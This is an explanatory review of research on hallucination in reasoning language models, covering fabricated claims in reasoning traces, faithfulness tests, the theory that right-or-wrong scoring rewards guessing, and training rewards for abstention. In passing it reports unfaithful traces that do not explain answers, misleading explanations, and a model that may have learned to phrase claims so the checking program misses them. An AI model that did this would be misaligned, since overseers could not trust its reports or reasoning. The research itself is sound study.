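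Chem-R produced exactly the right molecule from a written description 41% of the time. Its reasoning trace contained at least one fabricated claim for about 31% of the right answers and roughly 37% of the wrong ones, so a right answer is weak evidence that the trace is accurate.

The team also measured the share of claimed groups that were fabricated at four points in one model's training:

| Stage | Fabricated claims |
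|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After supervised training on chemistry with reasoning traces | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning that rewarded only answers (Chem-R) | 22.6% |
| After further reinforcement learning that also checked claims in the trace | 4.3% |

These results count against the simple claim that reinforcement learning raises fabrication. The rate was highest before any of this training, and answer-only reinforcement learning changed it by just half a point. The last stage, also reinforcement learning, cut the rate by about four fifths. It gave a right answer the accuracy reward only if the program found no fabricated claims in the trace. The choice of reward therefore seems to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning.

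However, these results come from one family of models in one subject. The first drop may only reflect the model learning chemistry. Li and colleagues ran the last stage only once, and the program that supplied the reward also measured the result, so the model could have learned to phrase claims in ways the program misses. The model also wrote its complete answer inside the trace more often (22% of the time, up from 14%). It may have been choosing a molecule early and then describing it, which would make its claims accurate without improving its reasoning.

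Li and colleagues also edited the reasoning traces to see whether the answers changed, which the Gemini study did not do. They took 669 questions that Chem-R had answered correctly and replaced the functional groups named in its traces with wrong ones. Only 5% of the answers became wrong, compared with 41% when they made the same change in the question. In a larger set, replacing the whole trace with one about another molecule made about 30% of correct answers wrong. Chem-R therefore used its traces, but mostly not their claims about functional groups. False statements in a trace may cause more wrong answers on closed-book questions, where the model can't take the facts from the question.

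### True statements that don't explain the answer

Many of the functional groups that the team replaced were really in the molecule, but the answer hardly depended on them. A trace can therefore be accurate without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. In their tests, Yao and colleagues rarely found answers that openly contradicted their traces.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces by reversing questions. When they asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, while the salt flat is in Argentina, in the Southern. Each step was true, and it correctly answered no. But when they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model wrongly answered no in 126 of 200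 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The comparison of hemispheres in the first trace therefore can't fully explain the model's answers.

The team tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten attempts at each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general tendency to answer either yes or no to questions of that type. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, 13.5%, and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84% with reasoning off and 0.04% with a short reasoning budget, so reasoning seems to have made it more consistent.

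A much larger budget raised Claude's rate slightly. The model declined to answer at least once on 27% of questions with the small budget and on 6.5% with the large one. It made up reasons for a yes or a no on some of the questions it no longer declined.

These rates are probably lower than the overall rate of unfaithfulness, because a model that answers consistently for unstated reasons passes the test. Some flagged pairs may have a cause other than unfaithfulness, since rewording a question can change which facts a model recalls. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones.

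Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Other models then predict its verdict on a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. If the explanation is faithful, it should improve their predictions:

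gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.3 because the explanation removed 30% of the errors. Across 18 models, gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Most of the tests used explanations models give to users, but the team reached the same conclusion with reasoning traces.

Some explanations were seriously misleading. Among GPT-5.2's explanations, 7.7% led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of not intervening, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

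Results differ widely between models and tests. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 open-weight models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted it better than model size did. For more recent models, the evidence comes mainly from developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra suggests the model's traces are less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its models, but its internal tests show improvement in the more powerful ones.

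### What outsiders can check

Developers often show users only a summary of the reasoning trace or hide it entirely. Davies and Bearman give two reasons for withholding the full text: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

Yu and colleagues use an arithmetic problem to show what outsiders miss when they see only a summary of a model's reasoning. Asked for the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33, a model answers 27 instead of 3. The full trace shows that it took the remainder of 1024 to be 29 instead of 1, then used that figure in later steps. A summary might mention only that the model used modular arithmetic and got 27. An outsider could still work out that the answer is wrong, but not where the mistake began.

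Outsiders can fact-check the claims in a summary of a reasoning trace, but they can't calculate the trace's error rate because they don't know what the summary left out, which may include false statements.

Trace faithfulness is even harder to measure. Davies and Bearman recommend three kinds of test. One adds a hint to the question and checks whether the trace mentions it. Another alters the trace to see whether the answer changes. The third rewords the trace without changing its meaning. A drop in performance would suggest that the exact wording carried hidden information. The last two tests require the full trace. The first gives an unclear result if only a summary is available, because the summary may omit a hint that the trace mentioned.

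Reversed questions and Mayne's prediction test still work without the full trace. Reversed questions reveal inconsistent answers, and the prediction test measures whether the explanation a user sees is informative, but neither shows whether the hidden trace is faithful.

Davies and Bearman report that no leading developer publishes results from a full set of faithfulness tests, and they recommend giving qualified outsiders access to complete traces. Several developers gave the evaluation group METR such access for a pilot risk assessment in early 2026. Other researchers can read the complete traces of open-weight models, as Nie's and Li's teams did, but the models they studied had at most 24 billion parameters.

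## Theory and training experiments: why models guess

In most of these tests, a model could have avoided a false answer by saying "I don't know", but often it answered anyway. In a widely cited paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining leaves a model with gaps in its knowledge, which it fills with plausible errors, and that developers then judge models by tests that reward guessing over admitting a gap. They support the first claim with a mathematical proof and the second with simple arithmetic and an assumption about how developers choose models. Vempala, in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, called the work "entirely theoretical", but other researchers have since run relevant training experiments.

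### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

Imagine a list in which half the statements are true and come from the training text, and the other half are random falsehoods. A language model can sort them if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also produce errors when it writes:

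error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid responses / possible errors) − δ

The fraction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold with the share of the training text those statements make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities.

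A model can learn to tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model that never saw a person's birthday can't tell the right date from a wrong one. Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a lower limit on the hallucination rate for such facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the 2025 paper extends it to models that answer prompts and can abstain. Apart from small corrections, a calibrated pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

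Facts that appear only once matter because their number indicates how many others never appeared. This idea comes from an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds in a survey belong to species that the observer saw only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

This limit doesn't account for every hallucination. Models are known for inventing references to books and articles, although most publications appear many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to the network itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database would.

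The proof is also compatible with a finished model that never hallucinates. Such a program could answer questions using a database and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. The proof implies only that it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, which is no disadvantage in a chatbot.

Reasoning can fix some of the errors that pretraining leaves, but it can't supply a fact that the model never saw, such as a person's birthday. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. R1 spelled out the word in its trace and correctly counted one. Models read text as tokens of several letters, which makes counting letters hard until the model writes them out.

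### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Suppose a model is 30% sure that the Carrow Point lighthouse opened in 1884. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing still scores higher on average at 5% or 1% confidence. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess at 30% confidence averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so the model should abstain.

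The general rule follows from the same calculation. With confidence c and a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, the average score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × L

This is above zero only when c is greater than L / (1 + L). A test designer who wants models to answer only above a confidence target t can set t = L / (1 + L) and solve for the penalty:

L = t / (1 − t)

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for a guess at 30% confidence |
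|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly pairs the 75% target with a penalty of 2, which corresponds to a target of 67%. AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1 corresponds to a target of 50%.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help, because a model that abstains would still lose points on all the other benchmarks.

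It is less certain that these benchmarks cause models to guess. The paper does not show a developer choosing a model because it guesses more, and developers can reduce guessing despite the incentive. OpenAI did so between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy on AA-Omniscience. The argument applies more directly to reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards like DeepSeek's, where the model is trained on the score itself.

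### Telling the model the penalty

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose an open rubric, meaning that each question includes the scoring rule for errors. For example, a prompt might specify that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right.

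They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four reasoning models and a simple way of reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows results without this check, then with it. The "wrong" column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct minus wrong, penalty not stated | Score at penalty 1, penalty stated |
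|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The check cut wrong answers by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

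The fourth column shows that an error penalty alone reverses that verdict, even if the model is never told about it. Stating the penalty also helps, because the models adjust to it. Grok 4's score, for example, rose from 2 to 22 without the check. Kalai and colleagues report that the check helped even when the prompt set the penalty at zero. But there they used a different version, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so the result doesn't show that the original check would have raised accuracy.

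When the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9 for an error, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have scored higher by declining every question, so stating the penalty did not eliminate their overconfidence.

One objection to open rubrics is that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt includes a 75% confidence target and still guess in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests with unstated scoring are closer to real use, but reply that the right penalty varies with the task and the user. Developers are therefore unlikely to agree on one, whereas a stated penalty lets everyone grade the same behaviour. This justifies using the method to test whether a model can control its guessing, but doesn't establish that the control will carry over to prompts without a target.

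Another objection is that better knowledge and web search will make abstention unimportant. Kalai and colleagues answer that some questions will remain unanswerable, and that right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess whenever a search finds nothing. They accept a third criticism, that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstained is crude. None of these categories fits a hedge such as "I would guess 1884", and a made-up acronym counts the same as a wrong capacity limit for a lift.

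### Training with a reward for abstention

The experiments with unanswerable mathematics problems showed that models refuse more when training rewards refusal. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on factual questions, most of which have answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on questions from the CRAG test, using two different rewards. Both rewards gave +1 for a correct answer. The right-or-wrong reward gave −1 for anything else, including "I don't know", while the three-way reward gave 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

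Suppose a model attempts a question 16 times and is right 4 times, wrong 6 times and abstains 6 times. The right-or-wrong reward gives each correct attempt an advantage of +1.73 and all the others −0.58, so training discourages abstentions as much as errors. With the three-way reward, the advantages are +1.44 for a correct answer, +0.16 for an abstention and −1.12 for a wrong answer. An abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong attempts outnumber right ones, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%.

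The table gives average results on CRAG and three other sets of questions when the models had no documents to consult. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 32% | 53% | 15% | 62% |
| Llama, right-or-wrong reward | 37% | 63% | 0% | 63% |
| Llama, three-way reward | 31% | 21% | 49% | 40% |
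| Qwen, before training | 23% | 61% | 16% | 73% |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong reward | 29% | 71% | 1% | 71% |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 19% | 13% | 69% | 41% |

This is direct evidence that right-or-wrong rewards can teach a model to guess. Both models almost stopped abstaining and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, while their error rates per attempt hardly changed. OpenAI's o3 differed from o1 in a similar way on PersonQA, although o3's error rate per attempt was also higher.

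The three-way reward reduced wrong answers by far more than it reduced correct ones, but Qwen answered only 19% of questions correctly, compared with 29% under the right-or-wrong reward.

The right-or-wrong reward did less harm when the models could consult retrieved documents. Llama's correct answers rose from 38% to 52% and its wrong answers fell from 54% to 48%. Qwen's wrong answers still rose, from 47% to 50%. The three-way reward again produced far fewer wrong answers, 19% for Llama and 15% for Qwen.

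Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, answering beats an abstention worth a points only when the model's confidence is above (1 + a) / 2. The next table adds this target to the results for Llama on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied confidence target | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
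| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more as the target rose, as the theory predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but they score the models by correct minus wrong answers, which implies a 50% target. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the model trained with the +0.5 reward would come first, at about 3 points, against −2 and −23 for the others.

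Supervised training on "I don't know" can make a model refuse questions it could answer. For comparison, the team sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the reference answer to "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong. The Llama model trained on these examples abstained on 91% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 2%. The model trained by reinforcement learning with the three-way reward scored 85%, so it had not learned to refuse everything unfamiliar, even though its training questions were all factual.

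### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng analyse training that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They present three theorems that they say explain why this training increases hallucination.

The first concerns noise in the gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the model's weights. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the variance of the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p). Li and Ng write that this variance is "extremely high" when p is small. But p(1 − p) is greatest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p does. What grows is the size of the noise relative to the average gradient, which is √((1 − p)/p):

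| Chance of a correct answer, p | p(1 − p) | Noise relative to the average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 9.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 31.6 |

Their proof correctly shows that on a hard question, the model usually receives no signal and occasionally a large one. In their own experiments, GRPO compares eight attempts at each question. If each attempt has a probability p = 0.01 of succeeding, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the question. That explains slow and uneven learning. A model that learns nothing keeps its existing false beliefs but doesn't acquire new ones.

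The second theorem is about entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability across possible outputs. Li and Ng argue that a model must keep its entropy above some minimum to find correct answers, and that this increases the risk of hallucination. However, they assume that the model keeps trying every unexplored output, and do not derive this from the reward. A model can earn the highest reward with zero entropy by always giving the same correct output. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which entropy collapses during basic reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the theorem requires. High entropy also doesn't necessarily mean more false claims, since the model may be varying its wording or sometimes abstaining.

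According to the third theorem, training can't correct a model that always gives the same wrong answer, because every attempt earns 0 and so the gradient is zero. This is right, and it describes a real weakness of rewarding only final answers, but it doesn't show that training leads a model into this state. A model that always says "I don't know" also earns 0 every time and would be equally stuck, so on a question the model can never get right, the reward favours neither a wrong answer nor abstaining.

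Wei and colleagues nevertheless found that, after right-or-wrong training, Llama hallucinated on nearly all of the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method answered correctly. Li and Ng's theorems don't explain this. A more likely reason is that the model learned to answer questions on which guesses sometimes succeed, and then also answered questions on which they never do.

### Checking each reasoning step

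Li and Ng developed Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO) to give the model a signal even when its final answer is wrong. They split each trace into sentences, and Vectara's HHEM classifier compares every sentence with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait, let me check". They add the average of these scores to the reward for the final answer.

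FSPO also adjusts the advantage for each sentence. If a trace reaches the right answer and has an advantage of +1.7, but one sentence contradicts the evidence, the tokens in that sentence get −1.7 instead, so training makes them less probable. If a trace has a negative advantage, the tokens in its supported sentences get a positive advantage.

Li and Ng trained three models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that each require several facts. The first three columns give hallucination rates before and after FSPO, calculated from their scores, and the last two give accuracy in mathematics.

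| | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained) | 62% → 42% | 52% → 17% | 61% → 48% | 65% → 90% | 36% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63% → 46% | 62% → 35% | 68% → 50% | 73% → 89% | 52% → 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74% → 59% | 63% → 33% | 88% → 58% | 78% → 86% | 33% → 68% |

Hallucination fell on every test while mathematics scores improved, so reinforcement learning can improve mathematics without increasing hallucination. But the table compares the FSPO-trained models with the same models given no further training, so some of the gains may come from ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions. The two instruction-tuned models also started with HaluEval scores worse than chance, so learning to give a valid reply could account for part of their improvement.

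A fairer baseline is GRPO with a reward for the final answer only. Li and Ng ran this comparison with the pretrained Qwen model and report that FSPO did better on both HaluEval and MATH-500 throughout training. They show the results only as curves. FSPO's traces were about as long as GRPO's. They were also more factual, as expected, because FSPO rewards factual sentences directly.

The method also needs reliable evidence for each training question. HHEM makes many mistakes on difficult summaries, and in FSPO such a mistake would penalise a true sentence or reward a false one.

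### Using the answer without reasoning as a reference

Wang and colleagues, who counted how often reasoning changed Qwen3's right answers to wrong ones, introduced MARGO in July 2026. The method needs no evidence passages and compares a model's reasoned answers with its direct answers. For each question, the model makes six attempts with reasoning and two without, and GRPO calculates the advantages across all eight.

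Suppose all six reasoned answers are wrong and both direct answers are right. Ordinary GRPO, using only the reasoned attempts, would give each an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from them. In the mixed group, each reasoned attempt gets an advantage of about −0.58 and each direct one +1.73, ignoring a small formatting bonus. The direct answers thus provide a training signal where, according to Li and Ng's analysis, learning would otherwise stall.

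Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA questions for which reasoning made a clear difference, good or bad. They then measured average accuracy on six sets of factual questions:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, reasoning off | 20.3% | 25.7% |
| Original model, reasoning on | 22.8% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary GRPO, reasoning on | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| MARGO | 25.5% | 29.6% |

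MARGO's gains of about two percentage points over ordinary GRPO come from mixing the two kinds of attempt, since both methods used the same training questions. MARGO also slightly improved accuracy on competition mathematics. The choice of questions mattered a great deal. Qwen3-4B trained on the same number of randomly chosen TriviaQA questions had an average accuracy of 22.9%, almost the same as before training.

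Wang and colleagues present MARGO as a way to reduce hallucination, but they report only accuracy. Its correctness reward gives −1 to everything except a correct answer, so an abstention is penalized as much as a false claim. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, a reward of this kind almost eliminated abstention and often increased wrong answers. MARGO may have done the same while raising accuracy, but checking this would require separate counts of wrong answers and abstentions.

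### From small models to frontier models

All the models in these training experiments had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, but the experiments can still establish a cause. Wei and colleagues started from the same model, used the same questions and changed only the reward, so the difference in abstention must come from the reward. The arithmetic does not depend on a model's size, so a larger model trained on the same reward would have the same incentive to guess.

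The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Small models answer few questions correctly, so a change in how often they guess affects a large share of questions. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of AA-Omniscience correctly, which leaves fewer questions on which it could guess or abstain. A larger model may also estimate its own uncertainty better and lose fewer correct answers when it is trained to abstain.

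Frontier models also receive a mixture of rewards, including preference-based ones that can encourage or discourage abstention. The small experiments don't include this mixture, so they can't show how much of the guessing in a model such as o3 came from rewards for correct answers.

Tests of finished frontier models can't settle this either. The four models that scored below zero at high penalties were clearly overconfident, but that overconfidence could have come from any stage of training. To identify the cause, a developer would have to train two copies of a large model with different rewards for abstaining and publish each copy's correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

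## How results change with the test, and proposals for better evaluation

Until a developer publishes an experiment like that, most people will choose between models using leaderboards, which often disagree. In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first in a suite of four factuality tests from Google DeepMind. It also did best of the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA. But on Vectara's newer summarisation leaderboard, it had a hallucination rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25.

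### One model, several error rates

Several teams have tested GPT-5 on closed-book questions, and their results show how much the conditions matter. One set of figures comes from FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of the Google DeepMind suite. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an article for journalists, reports that GPT-5 answered 55.7% of those questions correctly and declined 13%, so it must have been wrong on about 31%. The table puts this beside earlier results, all as shares of all questions:

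| Test of GPT-5 | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, invited to abstain, reasoning off (Zhao and colleagues) | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| SimpleQA, invited to abstain, short reasoning (Zhao and colleagues) | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| SimpleQA, no penalty stated (Kalai and colleagues) | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| FACTS Parametric | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| AA-Omniscience, told that abstaining beats being wrong, high effort | 39% | 49% | 12% |

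On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers ranges from 15% to 44%, mostly because of differences in abstention. From the second row to the third, correct answers rise by only eight points, while abstentions fall from 44% to 7%. Reasoning effort probably explains part of the difference, since GPT-5 was wrong on about 24% of questions when Zhao and colleagues raised its effort to high. The rest could come from the prompts or from changes OpenAI made to the model between the two studies.

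The instruction to abstain doesn't predict the result by itself either. GPT-5 received it on AA-Omniscience and still gave more wrong answers than on any other test in the table, probably because the questions are harder.

### Whether tests rank models alike

A rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of a group of models. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. The 12 pairs of models that Yao and colleagues tested on SimpleQA and TriviaQA allow a rough calculation. Ranking the pairs on each test by the change in accuracy from the counterpart to the reasoning model gives a correlation of 0.53.

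That is only moderate agreement, even though both tests consist of English questions answered from memory and the same model graded both. Most of the disagreement comes from DeepMath-Zero and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which each gained on one test and lost on the other. With only 12 pairs, a correlation this far from zero would arise about 8% of the time even if results on the two tests were unrelated. Several of the SimpleQA changes are so small that their order is mostly due to chance.

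Comparing closed-book tests with summarisation tests is harder because different companies run the leaderboards. Artificial Analysis lists each effort setting separately, so Claude Fable 5.2 takes the top three places. The two Gemini 4 models with the lowest hallucination rate there ran at different settings (medium for Carbon, high for Argon). Vectara's account of its newer leaderboard lists models such as GPT-5 and Grok-4 without their settings. A developer may also change the model behind a name, so two leaderboards may list different builds under the same name.

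Someone who matches models across the two leaderboards by hand may find only a few with comparable scores on both. With five models, a correlation of 0.9 or more in either direction would occur by chance about once in 12 comparisons. If one model did well on recall and badly on summaries, and another did the reverse, that would show that the two kinds of test can disagree, but not how often they do.

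It is better for one team to run both kinds of test on the same models. Jiang and colleagues did this with 20 general-purpose models, 15 reasoning models and two that combined both modes. They scored factual errors separately from departures from the supplied context. With 37 models, a correlation of about 0.33 or more between the two scores would be unlikely to arise by chance. The result would apply only to Chinese-language tasks and to models from 2025.

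### The FACTS suite and its average

Google DeepMind (2025) developed the FACTS suite with Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions. It has four parts:

- Grounding gives the model a document and checks whether its response keeps to it.
- Parametric asks short factual questions that the model has to answer from memory.
- Search gives the model a search tool and tests whether it can find information and combine it correctly.
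- Multimodal asks questions about images.

The FACTS suite contains 3,513 examples, according to InfoQ (2026). Some are public. Kaggle keeps the rest private and runs the models on them itself, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. The FACTS Score is the plain average of a model's accuracy on the suite's four parts.

An average score can hide large differences between tasks. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives Gemini 3 Pro an overall score of 68.8, the average of four parts. The model scored 69.0 on Grounding and 46.1 on Multimodal, so its Parametric and Search scores must average about 80. A company that relied on the overall score would therefore underestimate the model for a chatbot with web search, and overestimate it by more than 20 points for reading charts and photographs.

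The average could also conceal the effect of reasoning training. Suppose this training raises a model's Parametric score by eight points because the model recalls more facts, but lowers its Grounding score by eight because it adds more outside information to its answers. Its FACTS Score wouldn't change. DeepSeek-R1 showed this pattern when it scored better than V3 on SimpleQA and worse on Vectara's leaderboard.

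Accuracy also counts abstentions as failures. GPT-5 got 64.3% of the Parametric questions it attempted right, but its average uses its 55.7% accuracy on all of them. Hacks/Hackers adds that Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of these questions, so its accuracy could be at most 55%. The FACTS team publishes accuracy on attempted questions separately, but the overall ranking still rewards guessing.

Google designed the suite, owns the platform that holds the private questions and makes the model that ranked first. Outsiders can't inspect those questions to check whether they suit Google's models, though this doesn't show that the results are biased. Google researchers have also revised SimpleQA, a test made by its competitor OpenAI. Google DeepMind says the new 1,000-question version, SimpleQA Verified, corrects the original's wrong reference answers, uneven spread of topics and redundant questions.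 A model's scores on the two versions may differ even if it behaves the same way on both.

### Right once or right every time

Most hallucination tests ask each question once. Artificial Analysis, for example, asks each model the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1 once. Suppose two models both give false answers 5% of the time. The first is always wrong about the same 5% of questions, and the second has a 5% chance of being wrong each time it answers any question. A single run would give them the same score. If a tester asked every question ten times, the first model would give at least one false answer to 5% of the questions and the second to about 40%.

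Which model is better depends on how people use it. A company could find the first model's errors once and write corrections. The second model's errors are harder to list in advance, but asking the same question twice would often expose them. The agreement check that Kalai and colleagues tested reduces wrong answers in this way.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of reliability on easy tasks. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related tasks. Each family began with a prompt that was simple to explain, easy for people without special knowledge and surprising for a leading model to fail.

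The team calculated three scores for 18 models. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. Family pass@4 measures whether a model solves the task at least once in several tries. Family pass^4 gives credit only if the model succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

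A strict score is bound to be lower than a lenient one, so the gap between them should be compared with the gap that independent errors would produce. If family pass^4 requires four right answers to each of four prompts, a model with an independent 97% chance of success each time would get all 16 right for only 61% of families. The best models did much better than that, so they must fail some families repeatedly and hardly ever fail the others.

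The gap is probably wider than it would be on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues dropped any starting prompt that five models all got right on each of four attempts. Most of the failures also weren't hallucinations of the kind that SimpleQA measures, since 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception tasks. Extra reasoning helped much less on those tasks than on text and symbols. The study is therefore mainly useful to hallucination research for its method, which other teams could apply to factual questions with reasoning switched on and off.

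### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun a similar test with questions that matter to the public. Its staff asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, 2026). They scored the replies for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, how current the information was, consistency, and balance on civic questions. For the first report, they annotated by hand several chatbots' replies to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

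Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave an old policy or figure as if it were current, and several gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a handful of cases, a chatbot answered inconsistently, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

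A yes-or-no grade does not suit some of these errors. If a chatbot describes the English rules without saying that they apply only in England, its answer is correct for a reader in Leeds but false for one in Glasgow. Outdated answers cause a similar problem, because a statement can match the training text but no longer be true when someone reads it.

The daily repetition shows that an answer changed but not why. A model picks its words partly at random, a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages, and a company may update its product overnight. The cause doesn't matter to someone who needs the right answer today, but a researcher who wants to know whether reasoning makes answers less stable would have to keep the model version and search results the same and change only the reasoning setting.

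Twenty-two questions are also too few to estimate an error rate, however often Full Fact repeats them. Asking them daily for ten weeks would produce 1,540 replies from each chatbot, but 70 replies to one question are little evidence of how it would answer others. If a chatbot had a persistent problem with three of the 22 questions (14%), it could plausibly have a problem with anywhere from 3% to 35% of similar questions.

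### How many examples a test needs

Small differences on a leaderboard may be due to chance. Suppose Vectara's classifier flags 10% of one model's summaries and 12% of another's. If we treat the two sets of summaries as independent samples of n articles each, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / n]

With 1,000 articles, about the size of Vectara's original set, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. The two-point gap is then 1.4 standard errors, and two equally faithful models would show a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. With the 7,700 articles in the newer set, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, so the same gap is about 4 standard errors and would almost never arise by chance.

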